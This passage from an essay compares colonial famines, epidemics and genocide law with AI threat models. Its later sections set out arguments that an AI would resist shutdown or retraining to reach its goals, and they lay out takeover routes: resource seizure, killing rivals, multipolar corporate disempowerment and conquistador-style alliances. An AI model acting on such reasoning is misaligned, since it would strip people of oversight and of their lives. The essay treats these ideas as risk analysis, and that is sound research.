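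Self-government did not follow population growth either. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, when the population was still falling, and after 1934 the government stopped recognizing 61 tribes while the population was rising. Existing treaties still matter because they belong to tribes as political bodies, however many people claim the ancestry. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that treaties from the 1830s had created a large reservation in Oklahoma that still existed, though it later limited the effect of that ruling.

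A tribe can therefore shrink while the number of its descendants grows. The Red Lake Nation in Minnesota required members to have at least one-quarter tribal ancestry. If a member with only tribal ancestors marries an outsider, and their descendants do the same, the children have one-half tribal ancestry, the grandchildren one-quarter and the great-grandchildren one-eighth, which is too little to join. The foreword to Liebler (2023), *American Indian and Alaska Native Populations*, reports a projection that membership under this rule would fall by more than 90 percent in a century. Membership would still fall greatly if ancestry from other tribes counted. The only workable way to keep the nation's numbers steady was to require less ancestry.

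## Laws and letters: what rulers knew and what they can be blamed for

No court can now try the rulers under whom these people died. The Genocide Convention of 1948 and the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, do not apply to earlier acts. Historians still borrow terms from these treaties, because lawyers have had to distinguish deaths a ruler wanted from deaths a ruler let happen.

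### Four states of mind

Suppose an official closes a depot that feeds 1,000 hungry people. If he closes it so that they will die, their deaths are his purpose. If he only wants to save money but is sure that many will die, he acts with knowledge. If he sees a serious risk and takes it, hoping they will find food elsewhere, he is reckless. If he never asks what they will eat, though any careful official would have, he is negligent.

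National courts often punish reckless killing, and sometimes negligent killing, but international law mostly requires intent or knowledge. Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers people who mean to cause a result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events." In 2009, judges in the case of Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read that phrase as requiring near-certainty, which excludes recklessness.

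Even with proof of knowledge, a conviction requires an act that fits a listed crime. The closest fit for a famine is extermination, which includes depriving people of food and medicine. It must be part of an attack on civilians that a state or organisation carries out as a policy. Under the court's rules, a deliberate failure to act can count as such a policy in exceptional cases, but judges can't infer a policy from inaction alone.

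The lawyer David Marcus proposed in 2003 to sort famines by how much the government was to blame. He wanted new criminal laws for governments that use hunger to destroy people or recklessly continue policies that are causing a famine. He ranked indifference to a famine one step lower and did not propose making it a crime.

Genocide has a stricter test of intent. Article II of the Genocide Convention lists five acts, such as killing, and requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The act most relevant to colonial history is Article II(c), deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically. In a 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice gave examples of such conditions, including denial of food or medical care, expulsion from homes and exhaustion from overwork. These count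 under Article II(c) only if the perpetrator ultimately seeks the deaths of the group's members. Conditions in the gold mines of Hispaniola match the examples but don't meet the test of intent, because the masters wanted the miners alive.

The destruction must also be physical or biological, as both sides accepted in the recent Myanmar case, according to The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal Intent to Destroy*. Suppressing a language or a religion doesn't qualify. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) explains that lawyers still disagree about whether intent requires purpose or whether knowledge is enough. If knowledge were enough, an official who starved a whole people to save money, certain that it would destroy them, could be guilty of genocide.

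### The Myanmar judgment

The newest authority on proving intent is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), delivered on 19 November. The Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted that at least 10,000 people were killed and more than 700,000 fled. deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, calls this the first such finding against a state in the Court's eighty years.

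Governments rarely write down a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer intent from a pattern of conduct. The Court demands "fully conclusive" evidence and accepts the inference only if no other could reasonably be drawn. Martin notes that the Bosnian case met this standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that the Croatian case did not meet it at all.

The judges kept the test but all agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. Klamberg (2026) notes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that other aims, such as forced displacement or collective punishment, don't in themselves exclude genocide. This matters for colonial history because a government that wanted land could also have intended to destroy the people living on it, so proof that it wanted land does not rule out genocide.

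The six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. The lawyer Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), partly agrees with them that the majority loosened the old test in practice while keeping it in form, but he still regards the majority's approach as legitimate. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the ruling makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

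The Court considered that soldiers had burned and razed Rohingya villages and that the authorities had resettled other communities on the land, a pattern that would be familiar to historians of settler frontiers. It also found three of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia had alleged. The one it did not find was evidently the prevention of births, which would mean that the judges found Article II(c) satisfied.

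Fifteen judges split nine to six even with witnesses, investigators' reports and seven years of argument, so historians with only a few letters from the 1850s are unlikely to agree more closely.

### Using people and removing them

Philosophers ask whether an act was wrong, whatever a court would say. Their oldest tool for judging acts that cause unwanted deaths is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It allows someone to cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend, if the act is otherwise permissible, the harm is not his means to the good result, and that result is important enough to justify the harm. The usual example contrasts a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that people nearby will die, with one who bombs the same people to spread terror.

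The masters on Hispaniola did not intend the miners' deaths, either as an end or as a means. Their conduct was still wrong under the doctrine of double effect, because gold was not a good enough reason for killing most of the island's people.

In a 1989 article, the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different test, based on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in his plan in a way that harms them, even if he does not want the harm itself. Some agents use their victims, as the masters used miners. Others treat them as obstacles to remove, as settlers did with people living on good pasture. Quinn thought both were harder to justify than harming bystanders, and that using people was the worse of the two because it treats them as material for someone else's purposes.

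The colonial record suggests that Quinn's distinction is a poor guide to which colonies were deadliest. A master has some reason to keep a worker alive, while a settler who wants land has no reason to keep its owner nearby. But their value as workers protected the Taíno very little, partly because Spaniards could replace those who died by raiding the Bahamas for more. This doesn't refute Quinn, who was ranking the wrongness of acts and not their death tolls.

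Epidemics carried by ships fall outside both of Quinn's categories, since nobody had any use for the infection. Famine relief also raises the question of whether letting people die is as bad as killing them. Officials who withheld grain could blame the drought for the deaths. That defence is weaker for a government that also taxed the victims and had taken on the duty of relief.

### Blame for what one did not know

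A ruler who didn't know that people would die may still be to blame for not knowing. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in 2003 and 2004 that this is much harder to establish than people think. His argument has four steps:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure of his own, such as ignoring a warning.
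3. He is to blame for that failure only if he knew it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing.
4. The chain can therefore end only in an act that he knew to be wrong when he did it.

Such acts are hard to identify in other people, so Rosen concludes that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. He applies this to moral as well as factual ignorance. In his example, an ancient slave owner to whom it never occurred that slavery might be wrong is not to blame for owning slaves.

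William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own arrogance or laziness, even if they never thought they were doing wrong. Elizabeth Harman went further in 2011, arguing that false moral beliefs don't excuse wrongdoing, because someone who thinks other people's lives count for little already cares too little about them.

The viceroy Lord Lytton seems to have believed that free trade would feed the hungry, which on Rosen's account may excuse him. But Temple had recently kept people in Bihar alive with imported rice, and the chief health officer of Madras was protesting that the new ration was too small. On FitzPatrick's account, Lytton is to blame if he dismissed this evidence. Harman's argument applies to anyone who understood the evidence and still put the budget first.

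Rosen's argument is strongest for the earliest epidemics, when there was no information for rulers to find, and much weaker for cases where someone had told the government what was happening.

### People who told the government

In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos preached to the colonists on Hispaniola against their treatment of the Taíno and asked whether they were not human beings. The Crown responded with the Laws of Burgos of 1512, which set rest periods and minimum food for workers but kept the labour system.

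Las Casas campaigned for stronger measures for decades. Early on, he suggested bringing in African slaves to spare the Taíno, a serious mistake that he later regretted. In November 1542 Charles V signed the New Laws, which banned the future enslavement of Indigenous people and barred new *encomiendas*. Existing grants were to return to the Crown when their holders died. The laws also exempted the few survivors on Hispaniola, Cuba and Puerto Rico from special tribute and labour so that their numbers could recover.

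Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws. In 1545 the Crown gave up the rule on inheritance. The ban on slavery survived, though officials enforced it slowly and allowed exceptions.

The New Laws are hard to reconcile with a royal wish to destroy the peoples of the Americas. Destroying them would also have destroyed the Crown's tax base. But the laws show that by 1542 the king knew forced labour was killing people. He still let part of the system continue when ending it threatened his interests.

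### Vaccine for some

Rulers could do little against smallpox itself until Edward Jenner published his work on vaccination in 1798. In 1803 Charles IV of Spain paid for an expedition, led by the doctor Francisco Javier de Balmis, to take the vaccine to Spain's colonies. Dried vaccine often failed on long voyages, so Balmis took 22 orphan boys and kept the vaccine alive across the Atlantic by infecting two more of them every nine or ten days with fluid from the last pair's sores. The expedition went on through Spanish America, and Balmis took the vaccine to the Philippines with a second group of boys, from Mexico. Estimates of the number vaccinated range from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand.

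The boys could not consent, and the Crown had an interest in keeping its taxpayers alive. But the voyage shows that a colonial government could deliver protection across an ocean within a few years of its discovery.

The United States did less, and chose whom to help. In May 1832 Congress voted $12,000 to vaccinate Native Americans, and doctors eventually vaccinated 40,000 to 50,000 people. The secretary of war, Lewis Cass, told his agent on the Missouri that no surgeon was to go upriver of the Mandan villages, and preferably none beyond the Arikara, who lived further south. In June 1837 a fur company's steamboat brought smallpox up the river. The Mandan had about 1,600 people before the epidemic and fewer than 150 after it.

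The historian J. Diane Pearson argues that Cass left these peoples out for political reasons. Distance and a small budget could also explain the decision. Either way, Cass knew what smallpox did and that vaccine prevented it, and he made the decision himself. North of the border, the Hudson's Bay Company needed its trappers alive. Its trader William Todd began vaccinating Cree people that autumn, and the epidemic largely spared those he reached.

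### Fort Pitt

In 1763, during a war between Britain and several nations of the Ohio country, Delaware men came to Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, to urge its garrison to leave. The fort's hospital had smallpox patients, and the trader William Trent wrote in his journal on 24 June that the garrison gave the visitors two blankets and a handkerchief from the hospital, adding "I hope it will have the desired effect." His firm later billed the army for the items, stating in the invoice that they were meant to spread smallpox, and the fort's commander approved payment.

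In July the British commander-in-chief, Jeffery Amherst, apparently unaware of this, wrote to Colonel Henry Bouquet and suggested spreading smallpox. Two groups of officers therefore seem to have had the idea separately, which makes it harder to dismiss as one man's cruelty.

The effect is uncertain. A captive who escaped in 1764 reported that smallpox had been among the Ohio peoples since the spring of 1763, before the visit. At least one of the Delaware visitors was alive weeks later, and smallpox spreads far better from person to person than on cloth. The intent is beyond doubt because the men involved wrote down what they wanted. Fort Pitt is so well known because almost nobody did this for the other epidemics.

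### Judging the cases

The table applies five questions to the main cases. "Gain" means that the deaths or hunger themselves benefited the rulers or settlers, apart from any profit they made from the policy that caused them. Several entries are open to dispute.

| Case | Cause known? | Deaths foreseen? | Help affordable? | Gain from the deaths? | Course continued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First epidemics in the Americas, 1518–20 | No | No | Hardly any | Helped conquest, but cost labour | Yes |
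| Forced labour on Hispaniola | Yes, by 1511 | Yes, by 1511 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smallpox on the upper Missouri, 1837 | Yes | Risk known | Yes | Disputed | Limit stayed in place |
| Measles in Fiji, 1875 | Yes | No, but foreseeable | Yes, quarantine | No | No, quarantine followed |
| First contacts in Amazonia since the 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes, for small groups | For some miners and ranchers | Varied |
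| India, 1876–78 | Yes | Yes | Largely | No, only savings | Yes, with a slightly better ration |
| India, 1896–1900 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Relief improved, too slowly |
| Bengal, 1943 | Yes | By summer 1943 | Partly | No | Until the autumn |
| Rinderpest in Africa | Partly | Seldom | Partly | Yes, land and labour | No, some governments fought it |
| Bison on the US Plains | Yes | Hunger, by the mid-1870s | Yes | Yes, land and control | Yes |
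| Rations in western Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, control | Yes |
| Sheep in south-eastern Australia | Yes, by the 1840s | Probably | Partly | Yes, land | Yes |

Whether people gained from a disaster is a poor test of whether they intended it. Lugard welcomed the effects of rinderpest, but nobody had spread it on purpose. The masters on Hispaniola gained nothing from the deaths they were causing every day. Gain matters more when the people who benefited could have stopped the harm at little expense, which is why the Canadian ration policy looks worse than the Indian one, though far more people died in India.

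The case for culpable indifference is strongest where rulers foresaw the harm, had the means to help and chose to carry on. Hispaniola after 1511, the Indian famine of 1876–78 and the Canadian rations all meet this description. Bengal does from about the summer of 1943, but the main failures there before that were negligent or reckless. The first epidemics do not meet it, though the Spaniards' conduct towards the survivors can.

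The single answer in each row hides disagreement inside governments. Almost every "yes" under "foreseen" depends on a letter from a doctor, friar or district officer to his superiors, who often had other advisers telling them the opposite.

### Was it genocide?

The historian David Stannard argued in *American Holocaust* (1992) that the destruction of the peoples of the Americas was the largest genocide in history. He accepted that disease killed most of them, but held that epidemics and deliberate violence worked together and that historians should not treat them separately. Guenter Lewy replied in *Commentary* magazine in 2004 that most of the deaths came from disease, which nobody intended. He considered massacres such as Sand Creek in 1864, which Congress condemned, to be local crimes. He allowed that some episodes might be called genocidal, but not the whole history.

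Both positions are too broad. Stannard is right that war and forced labour made epidemics deadlier, as the Cherokee case shows. But genocide under the convention requires intent by particular people, which a high death toll can't establish. Lewy's point about disease is sound for the first epidemics but is a weaker answer to charges under Article II(c), which concern hunger and expulsion. The convention also covers the destruction of a group "in part," so a genocide need not extend over a whole continent.

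Patrick Wolfe argued in a 2006 article that settlers who want land need its owners gone, while owners of enslaved Africans profited when the enslaved population grew. He called settler invasion "a structure not an event" because the pressure on the land's owners continues through removal, the division of reservations and the taking of children. Wolfe did not claim that this was always genocide. His theory explains why different officials in different decades kept producing similar results. But a structure has no state of mind, so it can't meet the legal test by itself.

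Jeffrey Ostler and Benjamin Madley supply evidence about individuals. Ostler argues in *Surviving Genocide* (2019) that American leaders preferred to get land by treaty but considered wars of extermination legitimate when Native nations refused. In 1790 Secretary of War Henry Knox ordered the army to "extirpate, utterly, if possible" a group of Shawnee and other fighters in Ohio, whom he called bandits. An order against fighters is weaker evidence of intent to exterminate than an order against a whole people, though Ostler thinks soldiers often ignored the difference.

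Madley's case for California is the strongest. The state's first governor told the legislature in 1851 to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indigenous population was extinct. The state then paid for 24 militia expeditions, which killed at least 1,340 people by Madley's count, and Congress repaid much of the cost. This combination of a stated expectation, public money and repeated killing is close to the pattern that the International Court accepted for Myanmar.

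Gary Clayton Anderson argued in *Ethnic Cleansing and the Indian* (2014) that American policy aimed to move people off their land and should be called ethnic cleansing rather than genocide. The six dissenting judges made nearly the same argument. The Myanmar ruling weakens it as a general defence, since wanting to displace people no longer rules out wanting to destroy them. It is still a good defence where an aim of removal explains the evidence as well as an aim of destruction does, which is probably true of much of the United States east of the Mississippi and less true of California in the 1850s.

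Canada's ration policy falls between the two. Macdonald accepted a risk of death when he promised to hold back emergency food. If Dewdney meant hunger to drive the Cree away, his goal was displacement, but he knew hunger could kill, so he was at least reckless. Neither man's conduct is clearly genocide under the purpose test.

### "Wilful starvation"

In June 2026 the argument reached the National Portrait Gallery in London. A 40-minute film by the artist Helen Cammock, on display there for ten months, referred to "the wilful starvation of the Indian population by Winston Churchill." The historian Andrew Roberts called this a "bare-faced lie" in an open letter that more than fifty members of the House of Lords signed, according to kmfm's *Artwork blaming Churchill for mass starvation taken down from National Portrait Gallery*. Cammock withdrew the film herself, though some headlines attributed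 the removal to the gallery. Artlyst's *Helen Cammock Withdraws National Portrait Gallery Installation After Churchill Row* describes a week of growing pressure before she did so.

Much of the quarrel was about the word "wilful". Roberts took it as a charge that Churchill had deliberately inflicted the famine, and Goldman, in *Churchill wasn't the villain of the Bengal Famine. Japan was*, objected to the claim that he had "wilfully" starved Indians. There is no evidence that Churchill wanted Bengalis to die. But in English law "wilful" doesn't always mean intending harm. In 1980 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *R v Sheppard* that a parent wilfully neglects a child if he knows that its health is at risk, or fails to notice because he doesn't care.

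By that standard, the charge has some force for the War Cabinet's refusal of ships in September 1943, but little for its refusal in January. The charge also wrongly treats the whole Indian population as the victims, when they were mostly the rural poor of one province, and blames one man, when ministers in Calcutta and the viceroy's government made decisions that did as much harm.

Roberts's letter attributed the famine to a typhoon, but Pearson pointed out in *The Wrong Storm* that the storm was a cyclone. The larger objection is that the harvest failed most in the west of Bengal, while most of the excess deaths were in the east. Roberts also argued that Churchill had told the cabinet to make every effort to help and had asked other leaders for grain. Churchill did send such an instruction to the incoming viceroy in October 1943, but that was two weeks after the refusal of ships. He asked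 President Roosevelt for ships in April 1944, four months after deaths had peaked.

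## How writers on AI use indifference as a threat model

Some writers on AI fear that a future misaligned AI would treat all of humanity much as the uncaring parent in the *Sheppard* ruling treats a sick child. They argue that it would be indifferent to people, giving them no weight and harming them without aiming to.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. A very capable AI system pursues some goal.
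2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, land and materials.
3. The system gives human life no weight.
4. People cannot stop it.

If all four premises hold, the system takes or ruins what people need to live, and they die as a side effect. Short versions of the argument often leave out the premise about power, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of the theory behind the first two premises. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis doesn't show that such a system is likely, only that it is possible.

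Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to count grains of sand will count more if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

Even an AI with a modest goal could use up far more resources than its owner intended. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the workshop, because more water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. The cartoon illustrates the risk but is not evidence about real systems.

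The premise that the system gives human life no weight depends on how developers build AI. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (February 2025) argues that developers do not write goals into modern systems. They adjust a system until its behaviour looks right, but it may have learned something that only resembles the intended goal. MIRI compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food was once a good sign of nutrition. That taste now leads people to junk food.

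MIRI also points out that most possible goals would be bad for people. This adds little by itself, because training does not pick goals at random. The premise depends entirely on the claim that training can't reliably instil concern for people.

On the premise about power, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer experiments than people do.

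### From atoms to crabgrass

The best-known sentence in this literature comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a system that can build things molecule by molecule and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He writes that it would feel neither hatred nor love for people, who are nonetheless "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

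Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that people may die from "the habitat destruction that ensues" when an AI system covers the Earth, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, reactors and computing centres (quoted on the website Quotewise). In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point by comparing people to ants whose nest lies where engineers want to build a reservoir.

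Gorillas are another common comparison. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses them, as does Bostrom, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Gorillas are close to extinction while a related, cleverer species dominates the planet. The comparison is mainly about power, since it would work just as well if people had hunted gorillas out of hatred.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known recent version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect people who build a superhuman AI to lose control of it by default. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

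*Book Review*, a long and mostly approving review, explains that the book's title applies only to AI built with something like current techniques. The reviewer would still add "probably" before "dies." MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in.

*The Problem*, which MIRI wrote independently of the book, describes three ways in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could wipe people out:

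- It could use up air, water, sunlight and food, or even human bodies, as raw material.
- It could kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals.
- It could build so fast that waste products and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

An AI system that killed people to prevent a rival would intend their deaths as a means, even if it felt no hatred, so its motive would not be indifference. If its projects deprived people of food, water or a liveable climate, the resulting deaths would be side effects, but a system able to plan such projects could also predict those deaths. In the terms used earlier for colonial officials, it would foresee and accept them.

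Soares deliberately combines the two motives. In his post *But why would the AI kill us*, he argues that an AI would harvest the energy stored in living things as well as the Sun's, and that fear of a rival would be reason enough to kill us even if it did not. Having two reasons makes extinction more likely, but historical evidence about indifference can support only the first.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

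Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not spare the Earth just because doing so required little sacrifice. The planet intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy. He points out that Bernard Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks, though that is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

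That comparison works only if the system has no concern for people at all, because rich people do give away money, sometimes very large sums, for things they care about.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans*, on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that slight concern for humans might not help, because "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." They describe a system with millions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. Its other preferences would distort that one. It might keep people but edit them to suit itself, hold them to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them.

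They offer these as examples, not predictions. In several, people survive in a future they would not have chosen, which is a much weaker conclusion than the book's title. The argument for extinction still depends on the system being almost completely indifferent.

Another reply is that people would remain useful. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. MIRI answers that the theory fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. For example, if a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI system, and the land that feeds that person would earn $50 a day as a solar farm, the system does better by taking the land. MIRI compares people's position to that of horses, whose survival depended on how fond people were of them once people had cars.

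### Many systems and no culprit

The researcher Andrew Critch wanted to show that people could die out without any single system seizing power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about competing companies:

1. Software that automates management spreads through every industry, because companies that refuse it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, and within a few years they replace almost all their workers, on generous terms.
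3. They supply people with cheap goods, so regulators, who look for harm to consumers, have no case against them.
4. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down.
5. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front.

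Critch concludes that making each system care about people would help but might not be enough, and that societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. The story is invented, so it can show only that such an outcome is coherent. Its weakest step is the long period in which people see what is happening and do not act, though he notes that governments could stop the companies only through a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

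*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on them. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, these reasons would weaken, and institutions might stop protecting people even though nobody had decided to abandon them.

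Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people remain comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If an acre earns its owner $500 a year growing food and $5,000 a year under a data centre, the owner has a strong reason to stop growing food. People without wages then can't afford the food that is left. This would be an entitlement failure, like the one Bengal's labourers suffered in 1943.

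Kulveit and colleagues argue that as people lost economic power, their political power would weaken too, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Voters would then find it harder to tax the data centres or ration land. Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

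Other researchers now treat such accounts as a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, contrasts gradual accounts with those in which AI rapidly seizes control. He complains that in the gradual ones society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why opposition might fail, but say much less about how it might succeed.

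### Who cites colonial history, and for what

Most of these writers illustrate indifference with plants and animals. Only Kokotajlo and Kulveit's group discuss colonial history at any length, and they use it to make other points.

| Writer | Comparison | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Destruction of habitat | Death as a by-product of construction |
| Hawking | Ants in the path of a reservoir | Harm without malice |
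| MIRI | Crabgrass at a construction site | Harm without malice |
| MIRI | Horses after the car | Loss of protection once labour has no value |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Indigenous cultures in North America today | Loss of influence |
| Kokotajlo | Spanish and Portuguese conquests | A small force winning great power |

In a passage about culture, Kulveit and colleagues write that many Indigenous peoples in North America now produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties with one another than before, yet have little influence within modern states. They suggest that human culture could end up in a similar position beside a culture made by AI. Their comparison is about relative disempowerment and does not include the earlier epidemics and famines.

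The conquest comparison comes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who asks in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) how so few Europeans could defeat such large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks that the Europeans' technology was only somewhat better than their opponents', and that they won through experience, diplomacy and local allies. Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital.

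He infers that an AI might take over the world without godlike technology by advising one human faction, helping it win, and ending up as the real ruler.

Readers objected that Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, had left out disease. He first added that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption," then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had fled their capital, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. Later in 2020, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

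His argument is strongest for Afonso, whose victories involved no plague, and weakest for Peru, where by his own account a devastating plague and a civil war were under way when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo wants to show that a small group can win control through skill, so the more smallpox explains the Spanish conquest, the weaker his case becomes. A writer who used the colonial deaths as a model of indifference would need disease, hunger and lost land to have killed most of the victims. Both claims can be true, because Kokotajlo's is about how the Spaniards won and the other is about why so many people died under their rule. His evidence bears on whether people could stop a capable AI, and the death tolls bear on what might happen to them if they could not.

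He came closest to connecting the two in a forum comment, where he suggested that disease mattered more after the first conquests because it left too few people to compete with settlers. He wrote that the east coast of America might look different if twenty times as many people had been living there when the colonists began to arrive.

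## Testing the AI comparison against the colonial record

Kokotajlo's remark about the emptied American coast is one of the few by a writer on AI to link the colonial deaths to what might happen to people under a stronger power. The death tolls are relevant only if the conditions that caused so many colonised people to die would also be present with AI.

### What the actor knows

The epidemics, which caused the largest losses, are the weakest comparison on this point. The Spaniards who brought smallpox to Mexico in 1520 did not know how it spread and could have done little about it if they had. An AI system able to run mines, power stations and factories would know that people need food, water and a bearable climate. Its position would be closer to that of Lytton's government in 1877, whose own health officer in Madras protested that the relief ration was too small, or that of the War Cabinet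 in September 1943, which had the viceroy's telegrams about the Bengal famine.

The 54.5 million people lost in the Americas are therefore a poor measure of what indifference can do, because germs would have killed an unknown share of them even under the kindest rulers. The 14.6 million deaths in three Indian famines are a better measure because officials knew that people were starving, although in 1896 the news often reached them late.

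Reports of deaths changed how officials acted. Madras raised the ration within months, and in November 1943 the army began distributing food in Bengal. The reports worked because they reached people who cared somewhat or feared blame. An AI system that gave human lives no weight would have no reason to act on the same information, so in this respect it would be worse than colonial rule.

A group of AI systems could still do harm that none of them foresaw. In Critch's story of competing companies, each firm might notice only its own small effect on soil and water. Rinderpest crossed Africa in much the same way, as armies, traders and herders each moved some cattle.

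### Whether people are useful

Most colonial rulers lost money when their subjects died. The Spanish Crown lost taxpayers, which is one reason it passed the New Laws, and the Hudson's Bay Company vaccinated Cree trappers because it needed their furs. This motive gave workers little protection where they were easy to replace, as on Hispaniola. Sheep farmers in Victoria wanted only the land, so they had no financial reason to keep the people living on it alive. An AI that could build machines to do its work would be closer to those farmers than to the Spanish Crown.

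In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could stay useful for a long time if the law let AI systems trade with them. At present an AI system is its maker's property. If its goals partly conflict with its maker's, the maker has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

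They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue. But they could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. If each bargain is worth 3 points to each side, both have more than 5,000 points after 1,667 bargains, and attacking is no longer the better choice.

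The model leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally just lead to more bargains. That is true only if the impatience is mild. If a system values each bargain 0.06 percent less than the one before, the endless series is worth 5,000 points to it (3 divided by 0.0006), and a more impatient system does better by attacking. At one bargain a day, 0.06 percent per bargain is a discount of about 20 percent a year.

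Human work also has to keep its value. Suppose a system wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers even if its robots would do the job better, because steering the robots would use computing power it needs to find primes. If it is short of energy instead, this argument fails, because people use energy too. The system would then do best to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark." They also accept that an AI able to win with almost no losses would have no reason to keep trading. To delay the arrival of such an AI, they would deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves.

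In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses colonial history to argue against the hope that superintelligences would trade with humans. He writes that economics never guaranteed that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because people's labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. A participant in the online discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* pointed out that colonists did buy large tracts of the United States. The reply was that trade was very minor compared with theft.

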